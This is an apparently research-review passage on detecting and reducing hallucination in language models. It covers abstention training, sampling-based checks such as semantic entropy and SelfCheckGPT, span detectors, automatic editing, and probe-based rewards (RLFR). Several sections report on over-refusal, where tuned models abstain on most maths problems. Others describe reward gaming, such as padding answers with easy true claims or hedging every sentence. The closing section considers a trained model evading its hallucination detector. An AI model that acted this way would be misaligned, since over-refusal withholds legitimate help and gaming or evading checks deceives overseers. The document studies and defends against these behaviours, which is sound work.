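Learning to abstain on one kind of question doesn't guarantee good judgement on another. Zhang and colleagues tested refusal on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as those about invented concepts. Their tuned models refused 87 to 99% of them, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused at most 35%. These rates are weak evidence that good judgement transfers, because the test contained only questions that a model should refuse, and refusing everything would have scored 100%.

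In tests by Wei and colleagues, R-Tuning transferred badly, making the model abstain too often on some questions and too rarely on others. Before R-Tuning, the model solved 83.0% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. After R-Tuning on CRAG's factual questions, it abstained on 91.3% of them and solved only 2.4%. On questions that supply tempting answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", the R-Tuned model abstained only 5.8% of the time and was wrong 43.7%.

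Over-refusal probably explains only part of the maths result. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions also cut the share of solved problems, to 16.3%, so the training seems to have damaged the model's ability to do maths. The R-Tuned model may therefore have been right to refuse some problems. TruthRL avoided the damage and solved 84.6%.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that cover a wider range of reasons to abstain, including missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, and the decline occurred even in maths and science, which such training targets.

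One plausible cause is that reasoning training often rewards only a correct final answer, like the two-value reward that eliminated abstention in Wei and colleagues' experiments. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, training needs to teach the models to abstain when they detect an unsolvable problem, which should be easier than teaching them to detect such problems from scratch.

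Later results show that reasoning models can learn to abstain. The reasoning model GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA questions, and some Gemini 4 models now rarely give a wrong answer when they can't answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly. But both tests consist of difficult factual questions, so they don't show whether newer models also detect false premises or ask for missing details. AbstentionBench's broader finding may therefore still hold.

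### When only one detail is doubtful

R-Tuning and TruthRL mostly use questions with one short answer, where abstaining on the question is the same as abstaining on the fact. When a question needs a long answer, refusing it because one detail is doubtful also withholds the reliable details.

If a model applies a confidence threshold to the whole answer, it will refuse more often as answers get longer. Suppose an answer contains 20 independent claims, each with a 97% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so a model with a threshold of 75% would refuse to answer, even though on average 19.4 of the claims would be correct. If the model applied the threshold to each claim separately, it would keep them all.

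When a model's confidence in a claim is below the threshold, it can often make the claim less specific. If it gives 2012 a probability of 35%, 2013 15% and 2014 30%, no single year reaches 75%, but "between 2012 and 2014" has a probability of 80%. Kalai and colleagues propose a general form of this rule, in which the model gives the most useful response that it has at least t confidence in. They also list hedging, leaving out details and asking questions as alternatives to "I don't know", but their analysis covers only the choice between answering and abstaining.

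Training a model to leave out claims it is unsure of needs a reward for each claim, because a reward for the whole answer doesn't show which claim to remove. Each claim could score 1 if correct, 0 if omitted and −3 if wrong. However, the model could then raise its score by adding easy, irrelevant facts, so the reward would also have to depend on whether the answer covers what the user asked for.

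Hedges are also hard to score. Kim and colleagues don't count an answer that openly expresses uncertainty as a hallucination, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by adding "perhaps" to every sentence. A useful test is whether hedged claims are wrong more often than unhedged ones. For a related reason, R-Tuning's "I am unsure" wouldn't help in a long answer. A single statement at the end doesn't show the reader which detail to doubt.

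Leaving a detail out avoids the error, but the reader may not notice the gap. If the user asked when the clinic opened, the model should say that it couldn't establish the year. If the user asked only about the clinic's size, the model can leave the year out.

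## Self-consistency checks

A developer who can't retrain a model can still look for guesses by asking it the same question several times. A language model usually samples each token according to its probability, so its answers can differ. If it has learned from many documents that a clinic opened in 2014, nearly all the probability goes to that year, so the answers usually agree. The answers vary more when the model hasn't learned the date, because the probability is spread over several years. Agreement is therefore some evidence that the model has learned the fact.

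### One question, five answers

Suppose the clinic opened in 2014, but when a model is asked for the year five times, it answers 2012, 2012, 2012, 2014 and 2011. Four well-known procedures based on self-consistency would each handle these answers differently.

Majority voting returns the most common answer, 2012, without any warning. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for reasoning problems. The model writes several solutions, and a program counts only the final answers. This works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters.

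*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence of a main answer against the samples. In the most accurate version tested, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. For example, "The clinic opened in 2012" would score 0.4, because two of the five samples don't support it.

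Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "2012" and "It opened in 2012" belong together. If p(c) is the share of samples in group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

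The five answers form groups of three, one and one, so their entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If all five agreed, the entropy would be 0. Another version weights the answers by their probabilities, but simply counting them works about as well.

Chain-of-Verification asks new questions instead of repeating the original one. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them separately, and revises the draft. In one example, a draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked where she was born, the model correctly answered Chicago, and the revised list left her out. For the clinic, the checking question would be "When did the clinic open?"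 If the model answers it with the same odds as in the five samples, it has a three in five chance of confirming the wrong year.

### Acting on the entropy

With five samples, semantic entropy can take only seven values. The table lists four of them and a reasonable response to each when the question is factual.

| Answers | Entropy (nats) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 0 | Answer, but check a source first if a mistake would be serious |
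| Four agree, one differs | 0.50 | Answer if mistakes do little harm, otherwise retrieve |
| Three agree, two each differ | 0.95 | Retrieve, and abstain if no source gives the year |
| All five differ | 1.61 | Retrieve or abstain |

If the year is a minor detail in a longer answer, the system can rewrite the sentence without it. The thresholds should be set using labelled local data, as for any detector. They also depend on the number of samples, because the maximum entropy rises from 1.61 with five samples to 2.30 with ten. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum, which turns 0.95 into 0.59 with five samples and makes thresholds easier to compare.

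Five matching answers are weaker evidence than they may seem. A model that gives the answer 2012 with a probability of 80% will give it five times in a row about a third of the time, and ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

### Detection scores

To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and compared each with 20 further samples. Human labellers judged 73% of the sentences at least partly wrong, so guessing gives a PR-AUC of 0.73. SelfCheckGPT reached 0.93, compared with 0.88 for the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. It reached 0.53 on the harder task of finding completely wrong sentences in passages that weren't entirely invented, where guessing gives 0.30.

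Manakul and colleagues' method worked better with real evidence than with samples. When they replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article, the rank correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with ten samples per question on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, reached 0.69, as did a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states.

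Later comparisons favour trained detectors. Obeso and colleagues' probes clearly beat semantic entropy on long answers. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.58 for SelfCheckGPT-style scores, compared with 0.82 for a detector that combines 31 features, including semantic entropy. Sampling still has the advantage of needing no labels or access to the model's internals.

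### Bringing samples down to spans

The simplest way to score a word is by the fraction of samples that don't contain it. If all five samples contain "120 beds" but only three contain "2012", then "120" scores 0 and "2012" scores 0.4. The version of SelfCheckGPT that needs the least compute works similarly, scoring each sentence by its rarest word, and it still reached a PR-AUC of 0.86.

Counting words misses matches when a sample uses a synonym, such as "founded" instead of "opened". *SelfCheck-Eval* therefore also counts words with very similar vectors. This could cause errors with dates, because the vectors for 2012 and 2014 may be similar too. A word can also be missing because a sample never mentions the subject, so SpanUQ leaves such samples out.

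Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, built a sampling detector for the Mu-SHROOM competition:

1. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B, writes 20 answers to the question.
2. A program cuts the answer under test into short overlapping windows and looks for similar passages in the 20 samples.
3. Each window's score is 0.4 times the entropy of the matches' meanings, plus 0.4 times the entropy of their wordings, plus 0.2 times the share of samples without a match.
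4. The program marks windows above a threshold, adjusts their edges to fit words and phrases, and merges overlapping ones.

As published, the formula could score well-supported text higher than invented text. If all 20 samples contain the same matching words, the matches get equal weights, and the entropy of their meanings is ln 20, or about 3.0, the highest possible value. A window without any match has an entropy of 0. The program may handle these cases differently, but this flaw could explain why it marked some correct words.

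*Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) compares different models instead of repeated samples. It measures how unlikely each word of the answer is under several small models, each trained on one language. In one example, the text wrongly names Philip II as the last Habsburg king of Spain. "Philip" is much less likely under the Spanish model than under the others, which raises the word's score. A larger model then expands the suspicious words into spans.

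The table gives averages over Mu-SHROOM's 14 languages, calculated from the published results, with correlations measured against the soft labels.

| Method | Mean IoU | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Marking everything | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| *Ask a Local* | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 20 samples | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, GPT-4o with retrieval | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The sampling system is only slightly better than marking every character, and it does worse in Finnish, Swedish and Chinese. Creo and colleagues' method beats marking everything in only four of the 14 languages, although they write that it beats this baseline. The correlations show that both methods provide some information about which words are doubtful, but they are poor at locating where a span starts and ends.

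The GPT-4o system isn't a trained detector either, but it uses retrieved evidence. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* reports an IoU of 0.44 in English for the smaller GPT-4o-mini without retrieved evidence, still above the sampling system's 0.37. The nearest comparison for trained detectors is the mmBERT tagger trained on PsiloQA, which reached 0.62 on that dataset's 14-language test. The datasets differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

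Part of the weakness is specific to this design. Llama-3.2-3B didn't write the answers under test, so its samples reflect its own uncertainty rather than the original model's.

### How much hallucination the checks remove

A detection score reduces hallucination only when a system acts on it. Majority voting does this by choosing the most common answer among several samples. With 40 samples per problem, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K's school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. On CommonsenseQA's multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. Voting works best when many lines of reasoning lead to the one right answer and mistakes are spread across different wrong ones. For a fact the model hasn't learned, such as an opening date, there is nothing to work out, so voting only returns the most frequent guess.

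A system can also abstain when the samples disagree. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) compare this with their own training method, VeriFY, in *Do I Really Know?*. VeriFY teaches a model to answer, write and answer a checking question, answer the original question again, and abstain if its two answers conflict. The training skips the wrong answers in these examples so that the model doesn't learn them. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers on TriviaQA.

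| Model | Original, correct / wrong | Abstains on disagreement, correct / wrong | VeriFY, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 74.0 / 11.3 | 74.3 / 9.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 58.4 / 2.1 | 75.0 / 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.5 / 40.5 | 14.8 / 1.7 | 50.0 / 13.7 |

Abstaining when sampled answers disagreed halved Gemma's wrong answers and lost few correct ones. For Llama, it removed 12.7 points of wrong answers but also 21.5 points of correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a correct one is good. The small Qwen model hardly answered anything. VeriFY's results were more even across the models, though its training questions also came from TriviaQA. For Llama, the sampling check is still better than VeriFY if a wrong answer is more than about twice as bad as a correct one is good.

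Dhuliawala and colleagues tested Chain-of-Verification on biographies by Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. The share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. By these figures, unsupported facts per biography fell by about half, from 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell only slightly, from 9.3 to 8.8. On lists of people with a given profession and birthplace, wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

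The method works because models often answer a narrow question better than they write a long list. About 17% of the names in the original lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, where a model tends to agree with whatever fact the question contains. Hiding the draft while the model answered also helped, as did adding an explicit step to compare the answers with the draft.

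Chain-of-Verification can't supply a fact the model never learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest using retrieved documents to answer the checking questions, which would address this problem.

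### The cost in extra generations

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy and similar methods need at least five runs of the model, while a score based on token probabilities needs one. Comparing the outputs takes additional compute. The compute requirements below are based on the published set-ups.

| Procedure | Extra generations | Further work |
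|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 39 solutions | Counting the answers |
| SelfCheckGPT | 20 passages | About 160 prompts for an eight-sentence passage |
| Semantic entropy, short answer | 10 answers | 18 to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another |
| Chain-of-Verification, 12 questions | 26 prompts | None |

These numbers matter less for short answers, since ten replies of a few words each are a small amount of text. The model can also generate the samples in parallel, so the user may not wait much longer. Chain-of-Verification has to finish each stage before starting the next, although the model can answer the verification questions in parallel.

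A few samples are often enough. SelfCheckGPT's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.78 with 20 samples and 0.76 with four. Another way to reduce computation is to start with a score that needs only one answer, such as the lowest-window score from Qiao and colleagues, and sample more answers only when that score is inconclusive.

Long answers take more computation to check because whole samples are hard to compare. One biography may discuss a person's family while another discusses their career, and this difference doesn't show whether either is true. Farquhar and colleagues split the answer into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new replies to every question. At one question per claim, an answer with 20 claims requires 60 extra replies.

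### When agreement misleads

A model can repeat the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues say plainly that semantic entropy won't catch misconceptions learned from training data. They designed it for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. (Under Kim and colleagues' definition of the word, a fixed misconception could count as one.)

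In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors where all 15 samples had the same meaning as the model's main answer. These errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as Qwen and Llama models grew, while other errors became much rarer. If that pattern continues, sampling will catch a smaller share of errors in larger models.

On these repeated errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores are almost guaranteed, because the test selects errors whose samples agree. Trained probes also did worse on repeated errors, but still reached 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same kind of question.

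Asking a different model is a promising way to catch repeated errors. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states raised the AUROC on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. A team without access to hidden states could compare the two models' answers, though Tan and colleagues didn't test that.

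Training can also make a model's samples more alike. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and found that for 40% of the questions, all ten had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is then zero whether the shared answer is right or wrong. In a smaller comparison, the answers all had the same meaning on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the version trained to follow instructions. The effect depends on the training recipe, since the share was only 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. The measured share also depends on how the answers are grouped. Liu's main figure of 40% comes from grouping them by overlapping words, and a method based on vectors gives 79%.

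Li, Dai and Li (2026) try to reverse this in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*. They found that Llama-3-8B gave identical text in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. They then fine-tuned models on several wordings of each correct answer, hoping that wrong answers would start to vary in meaning as well. Semantic entropy's AUROC for Llama rose from 0.68 to 0.75 on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, but ordinary fine-tuning with one wording per answer reached almost the same score. The benefit of varied wordings was clearer on TriviaQA, where Llama scored 0.81 with them and 0.78 with ordinary fine-tuning.

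A low sampling temperature can also hide uncertainty. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. If a model gives 2012 a probability of 60% and two other years 20% each, samples at a temperature of 1 will show this spread. At 0.1, the three-to-one advantage of 2012 over each other year becomes 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to one, so practically every sample will be 2012. Vemula and Krishnamurthy used a temperature of 0.1, which probably removed much of the variation their method needs. Raising the temperature helps only up to a point. In Liu's test, the share of questions whose sampled answers all had the same meaning fell from 62% at 0.3 to 40% at 1.0, but only to 38% at 1.5.

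In long answers, one error can make the next ones look certain because the model builds on it. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims by four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28 to 34% lower on claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first one in a run, although the later claims were almost four times as common. Asking about each fact separately, without the earlier text, might expose more of these errors.

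Disagreement between samples can also be misleading. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and others just to 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly reported uncertainty. A question with many right answers, such as "Name a hospital in London", causes the same problem even with perfect grouping. A developer should check that a question has only one correct answer before using disagreement as a reason to abstain.

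## Correcting flagged spans and training on them

A program can use a detector's marks to edit the answer before anyone reads it, or to interrupt the model while it is still writing. Developers can also use the marks in training, so that the model makes fewer errors in the first place.

### Acting on a marked span

Suppose a detector has marked "2012" and "widely praised by patients" in the clinic answer.

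| Action | Result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight | The answer stays the same, with two spans marked | The reader has to do the checking |
| Delete | "The clinic has 120 beds." | The reader loses the opening date |
| Hedge | "The clinic may have opened in 2012 and has 120 beds." | The wrong year is still there |
| Retrieve and rewrite | "The clinic opened in 2014 and has 120 beds." | The editor or its source may be wrong |
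| Stop generating | "I don't know." | The reader also loses the number of beds |

Deleting only the marked year would leave "The clinic opened in and has 120 beds", so a program usually has to remove the whole claim.

The best action depends on the type of error. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026), which covers multimodal models, sensibly has its editor correct a flagged claim that contradicts the input, keep one that the input directly supports, and remove one that it can neither verify nor replace. The editor may not add facts, and it may change unflagged claims only as far as coherence requires. *HaloProbe* (2026) is stricter with image captions, where the editor may only remove flagged objects and repair the grammar. Since a model may ignore such instructions, a program should also compare the original and edited text and reject changes far from the flagged spans.

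### FAVA

Mishra, Asai and colleagues combined detection and editing in one model, FAVA, which they described in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024). It distinguishes six types of error:

| Type | Example for the clinic | Usual edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | "opened in 2012" | Replace |
| Relation | "acquired the Hale Group", when the group acquired the clinic | Replace |
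| Contradictory sentence | "The clinic has never admitted a patient." | Remove |
| Invented | "its famous Hale scanner", which doesn't exist | Remove |
| Subjective | "the best clinic in the country" | Remove |
| Unverifiable | "The nurses like to sing after work." | Remove |

In answers from three models of the time, entity errors made up 48.3% of all errors. An editor that can only swap names and dates would therefore leave about half uncorrected.

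FAVA first retrieves five documents from Wikipedia. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters then reads them and repeats the answer with tags marking the type of error, the text to delete and the text to insert. The model was trained on about 35,000 passages into which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had inserted errors.

Mishra and colleagues tested the editing on biographies by three models. The scores are the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports.

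| Editor | ChatGPT's biographies | Alpaca 13B's | Alpaca 7B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 58.6 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT, prompted, with retrieval | 62.7 | 43.9 | 39.2 |
| FAVA | 70.0 | 51.8 | 43.2 |

FAVA improved all three sets, while ChatGPT made its own biographies worse, even with retrieved documents. FAVA's score also depended on the evidence it was given. On Alpaca 13B's biographies, it scored 44.2 with one retrieved document and 50.1 with five that included the introduction to the person's own article. An editor can also raise this score by deleting doubtful claims, so the gains don't show how many errors FAVA replaced with the right fact.

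These editors are old, and a current model would probably do better than the ChatGPT of 2023. But small trained models can still be competitive at finding errors. In *FRED* (2025), a project on financial text, a fine-tuned Phi-4 detected errors in FAVA's data better than OpenAI's o3 did.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three kinds of repair on the same 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. A program split each answer into claims, and a verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The program repaired claims with a probability below 50%, either by replacing them with a passage from the source or by having a smaller model rewrite them. If a replacement or rewrite failed a check for new names, new numbers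 and unsupported content, the program tried a simpler repair and, as a last resort, deleted the claim.

Three models judged the results, and the table shows the verdicts of two, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Some percentages are calculated from the published differences.

| Repair | Text kept | Still judged hallucinated (Qwen) | Still judged hallucinated (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
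| Delete | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 74.8% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

The third judge, Gemma-2-27B, ranked the repairs in the same order but labeled more than 94% of the answers in each condition as hallucinated. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages. Before any repair, Qwen flagged hallucinations in 74.4% of the answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean.

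Counting only hallucinations makes deletion look best, but an empty answer would look even better by that measure. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends also reporting how much of the supported content survives. This second measure can mislead too if it only tracks length. In one of Mulakkayala and colleagues' examples, the program replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source about its confusing menu. The new sentence is faithful and counts as retained text, but the answer no longer describes the ambiance.

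The verifier also sent many good claims to repair. It caught 86% of the claims that overlapped a gold span, but only 40% of the claims it flagged overlapped one. As a result, the program edited 83.5% of the clean answers that reached it. This was about 8% of all clean answers, because the detector had already cleared 1,581 of the 1,757. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would have spared 451 of the 1,549 wrongly flagged claims but missed 83 more real errors.

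Span detectors can cause the same damage if the text they flag is deleted automatically. In Huang and Lane's tests, GPT-5-mini sometimes marked far more than the gold span, so deletion would also remove words that weren't labeled as hallucinated.

### Errors around the edit

Correcting a flagged span can also make unflagged text wrong. If the clinic answer later mentions a tenth anniversary in 2022, changing the opening year to 2014 creates a contradiction. In a calculation, every step after a corrected number may need to change. Regenerating the text from the first correction onwards is safer than replacing single words, although the new text then needs its own check.

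Asking the model to revise its answer without marking any errors is less reliable. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, had Llama-3.1-8B summarise hospital notes. Clinicians then counted the hallucinations without knowing which method had produced each summary. They found 29 in the original summaries, 31 after revision without a detector, and 25 and 22 after revision guided by each of two detectors. These counts are small, but they suggest that the detectors' marks were what reduced the hallucinations.

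### Training on corrected answers

Each correction also produces a training pair, because the edited answer should be better than the original. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. If the answers differ only in the year ("2012" versus "2014"), the identical words before it cancel out in the comparison, so small edits focus the training on the error.

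*RAG-HAT* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to retrieval-based answers. A detector finds hallucinated sentences and explains what is wrong, a GPT model rewrites the answer, and DPO trains the original model on the original and rewritten answers. The method also penalizes excessive caution, because the model could otherwise learn that saying less is always better.

Seethakantha and colleagues also trained a model on their revised summaries, which reduced the count from 29 to 15 without any revision at the time of use. Unsupported additions fell from 21 to 7, but contradictions stayed at 8. Ordinary fine-tuning on summaries written by clinicians raised the total to 57, perhaps because clinicians include things they know that aren't in the notes.

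### RLFR: rewarding good corrections

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, call the method RLFR and tested it on Gemma-3-12B-IT with prompts from LongFact++, the set of questions that call for long, detailed answers. It uses four probes, which all read the model's hidden states:

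1. A localization probe finds entities, which here include any specific claim that one could check.
2. A classification probe estimates whether each entity is hallucinated. Scores of at least 0.7 trigger the next step.
3. In a separate context, the model chooses to maintain, retract or correct the flagged claim, and writes a short continuation that does so.
4. A correction probe or a retraction probe estimates whether the continuation resolved the error. This estimate becomes the main part of the reward.

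For the wrong year in the clinic answer, a good correction would be "The clinic opened in 2014, not 2012," and a good retraction would be "I'm not sure what year the clinic opened."

Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to label the probes' training examples. The probes then replaced it during reinforcement learning, at about a ninetieth of the estimated cost. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it. Before training, 69% of Gemma's retractions of hallucinated claims were sound, but only 15% of its corrections fixed the error. Prasad and colleagues therefore capped the reward for retractions at about 0.65 and adjusted it during training to aim for 60% corrections and 40% retractions. Copies of the original model also checked that each continuation was readable and specific.

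The finished system can insert each continuation into the answer, and the model then continues writing from there. To improve the continuations, the model can write 32 candidates. The system takes the most common action among them and picks the candidate with the highest probe score.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Hallucinations fell by 58% with inserted corrections and the best of 32 candidates. According to the published counts, the original model produced an average of 17.5 hallucinated claims per answer and the trained model produced 15.8, a 10% reduction. Inserting corrections lowered the number to 9.6, a further drop of 35% of the original count, because the text after the corrections contained fewer errors. The corrections themselves resolved a net 2.2 of the remaining claims, or 13% of the original count, which left 7.4.

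The table compares this with other set-ups, in percentage points. Some of the entries are calculated from the same counts.

| Set-up | Changed model | Better later text | Corrections themselves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, corrections inserted | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, corrections inserted | about 0 | 33 | 8 | 39 |
| RLFR, corrections kept separate | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
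| RLFR, corrections inserted | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57 |
| RLFR, inserted, best of 32 | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

A developer who trains the model and then switches the probes off keeps only the 10 points, because the rest depends on monitoring every answer. Monitoring the untrained model already gives 31 points, so training and monitoring contribute most when combined. Training mainly makes the model better at dealing with flagged claims. After training, the model properly fixed or retracted 56% of the hallucinations the probes caught, up from 21%. Writing 32 candidates adds only about a point.

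The improvement in later text has at least two possible causes. A correction may keep the model from building on an error, or seeing several corrections may make it more careful. The model made about four fewer claims per answer when corrections were inserted, but even if all the omitted claims would have been wrong, their absence wouldn't fully explain the drop from 15.8 hallucinations to 9.6.

This makes the text more awkward to read, because the original error stays in the answer with the correction after it. A typical long answer has about six of these corrections. In about 3% of answers, a bad correction derailed everything after it. In one, the model was explaining a real Supreme Court case, wrongly said that it knew of no such case, and then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

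After training, the model also almost never maintained a claim, because only corrections and retractions could earn a positive reward. Before training, it had left 29 to 44% of wrongly flagged true claims alone when corrections were inserted. The trained model therefore offers almost no protection against the probes' false alarms, which occur about once per answer.

### One reward for the whole answer

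*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a much coarser signal, called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. A verifier compares the complete answer with retrieved documents and gives a reward of 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The clinic answer would get 0 because of the wrong year. Without that error it would get 1, because the sentence about praise doesn't contradict the documents.

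They compared this reward with VeriScore, which extracts the claims and rewards the share that the documents support. These are the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval measures how often another model prefers Qwen3-8B's answers over a reference model's.

| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
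| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The binary reward did best on both kinds of error, with little loss in AlpacaEval score. Its large lead on short questions probably comes from giving full credit to "I don't know", as in the refusal training described earlier.

A model can exploit either reward. It can raise its VeriScore by adding easy true statements. Adding three to the clinic answer would raise it from one supported claim in three to four in six, while the binary reward would stay at 0. The binary reward favours short answers, because every extra claim is another chance to score 0. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limits this shortening. When Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers.

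With a suitable penalty, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the lost claims were therefore wrong.

### Have finer signals beaten coarse ones?

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) rewards individual statements. The model splits its own answer into statements, checks each against reference documents, and rates how informative it is. Each statement's reward goes on its last token. In the clinic answer, the tokens "2012" and "patients" would get negative rewards and "beds" a positive one. A separate reward for informative sentences discourages the model from avoiding errors by saying little.

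This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average share of correct statements across three question sets from 63.9% to 68.6%, compared with 64.5% for DPO with feedback on whole answers. However, the share of biography prompts that the model answered fell from 84% to 79%, and for a Qwen model trained the same way, it fell from 73% to 59%.

This result seems to favor the finer signal, while Chen and colleagues' results seem to favor the coarser one, but neither settles the question. Wen and colleagues' method learns from new answers throughout training, while DPO learned from a fixed set, which alone could explain the difference in results. VeriScore checks individual claims but combines them into one score for the whole answer, so it doesn't identify which words were wrong. It also penalizes unsupported claims, while the binary reward penalizes only contradictions. Chen and colleagues planned to stop training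 once any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, but the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so the two models may not have stopped under the same rule.

The closest these papers come to a controlled test is a comparison between a binary reward and a 0-to-10 rating of the whole answer by the same verifier. The binary reward worked better because the model trained on the ratings learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. This supports binary scores over graded ones, but doesn't show whether locating errors helps. None of the papers includes a fair test of that, which would keep the verifier, training algorithm and questions the same and change only whether the penalty applies to the wrong words or to the whole answer.

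### Does the model learn to evade the detector?

A model trained against a detector might learn to evade it instead of making fewer errors. It could change its hidden states so that a probe no longer detects errors, or make kinds of errors the detector misses. Either would leave developers with a worse model and a detector that can't reliably find its errors.

RLFR has several safeguards against this. During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model can't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states. The readability checks and a penalty for departing from the original model limit strange text that might score well. The reward also depends only on how the model handles claims that the probes have already flagged, so the model is never rewarded for avoiding a flag.

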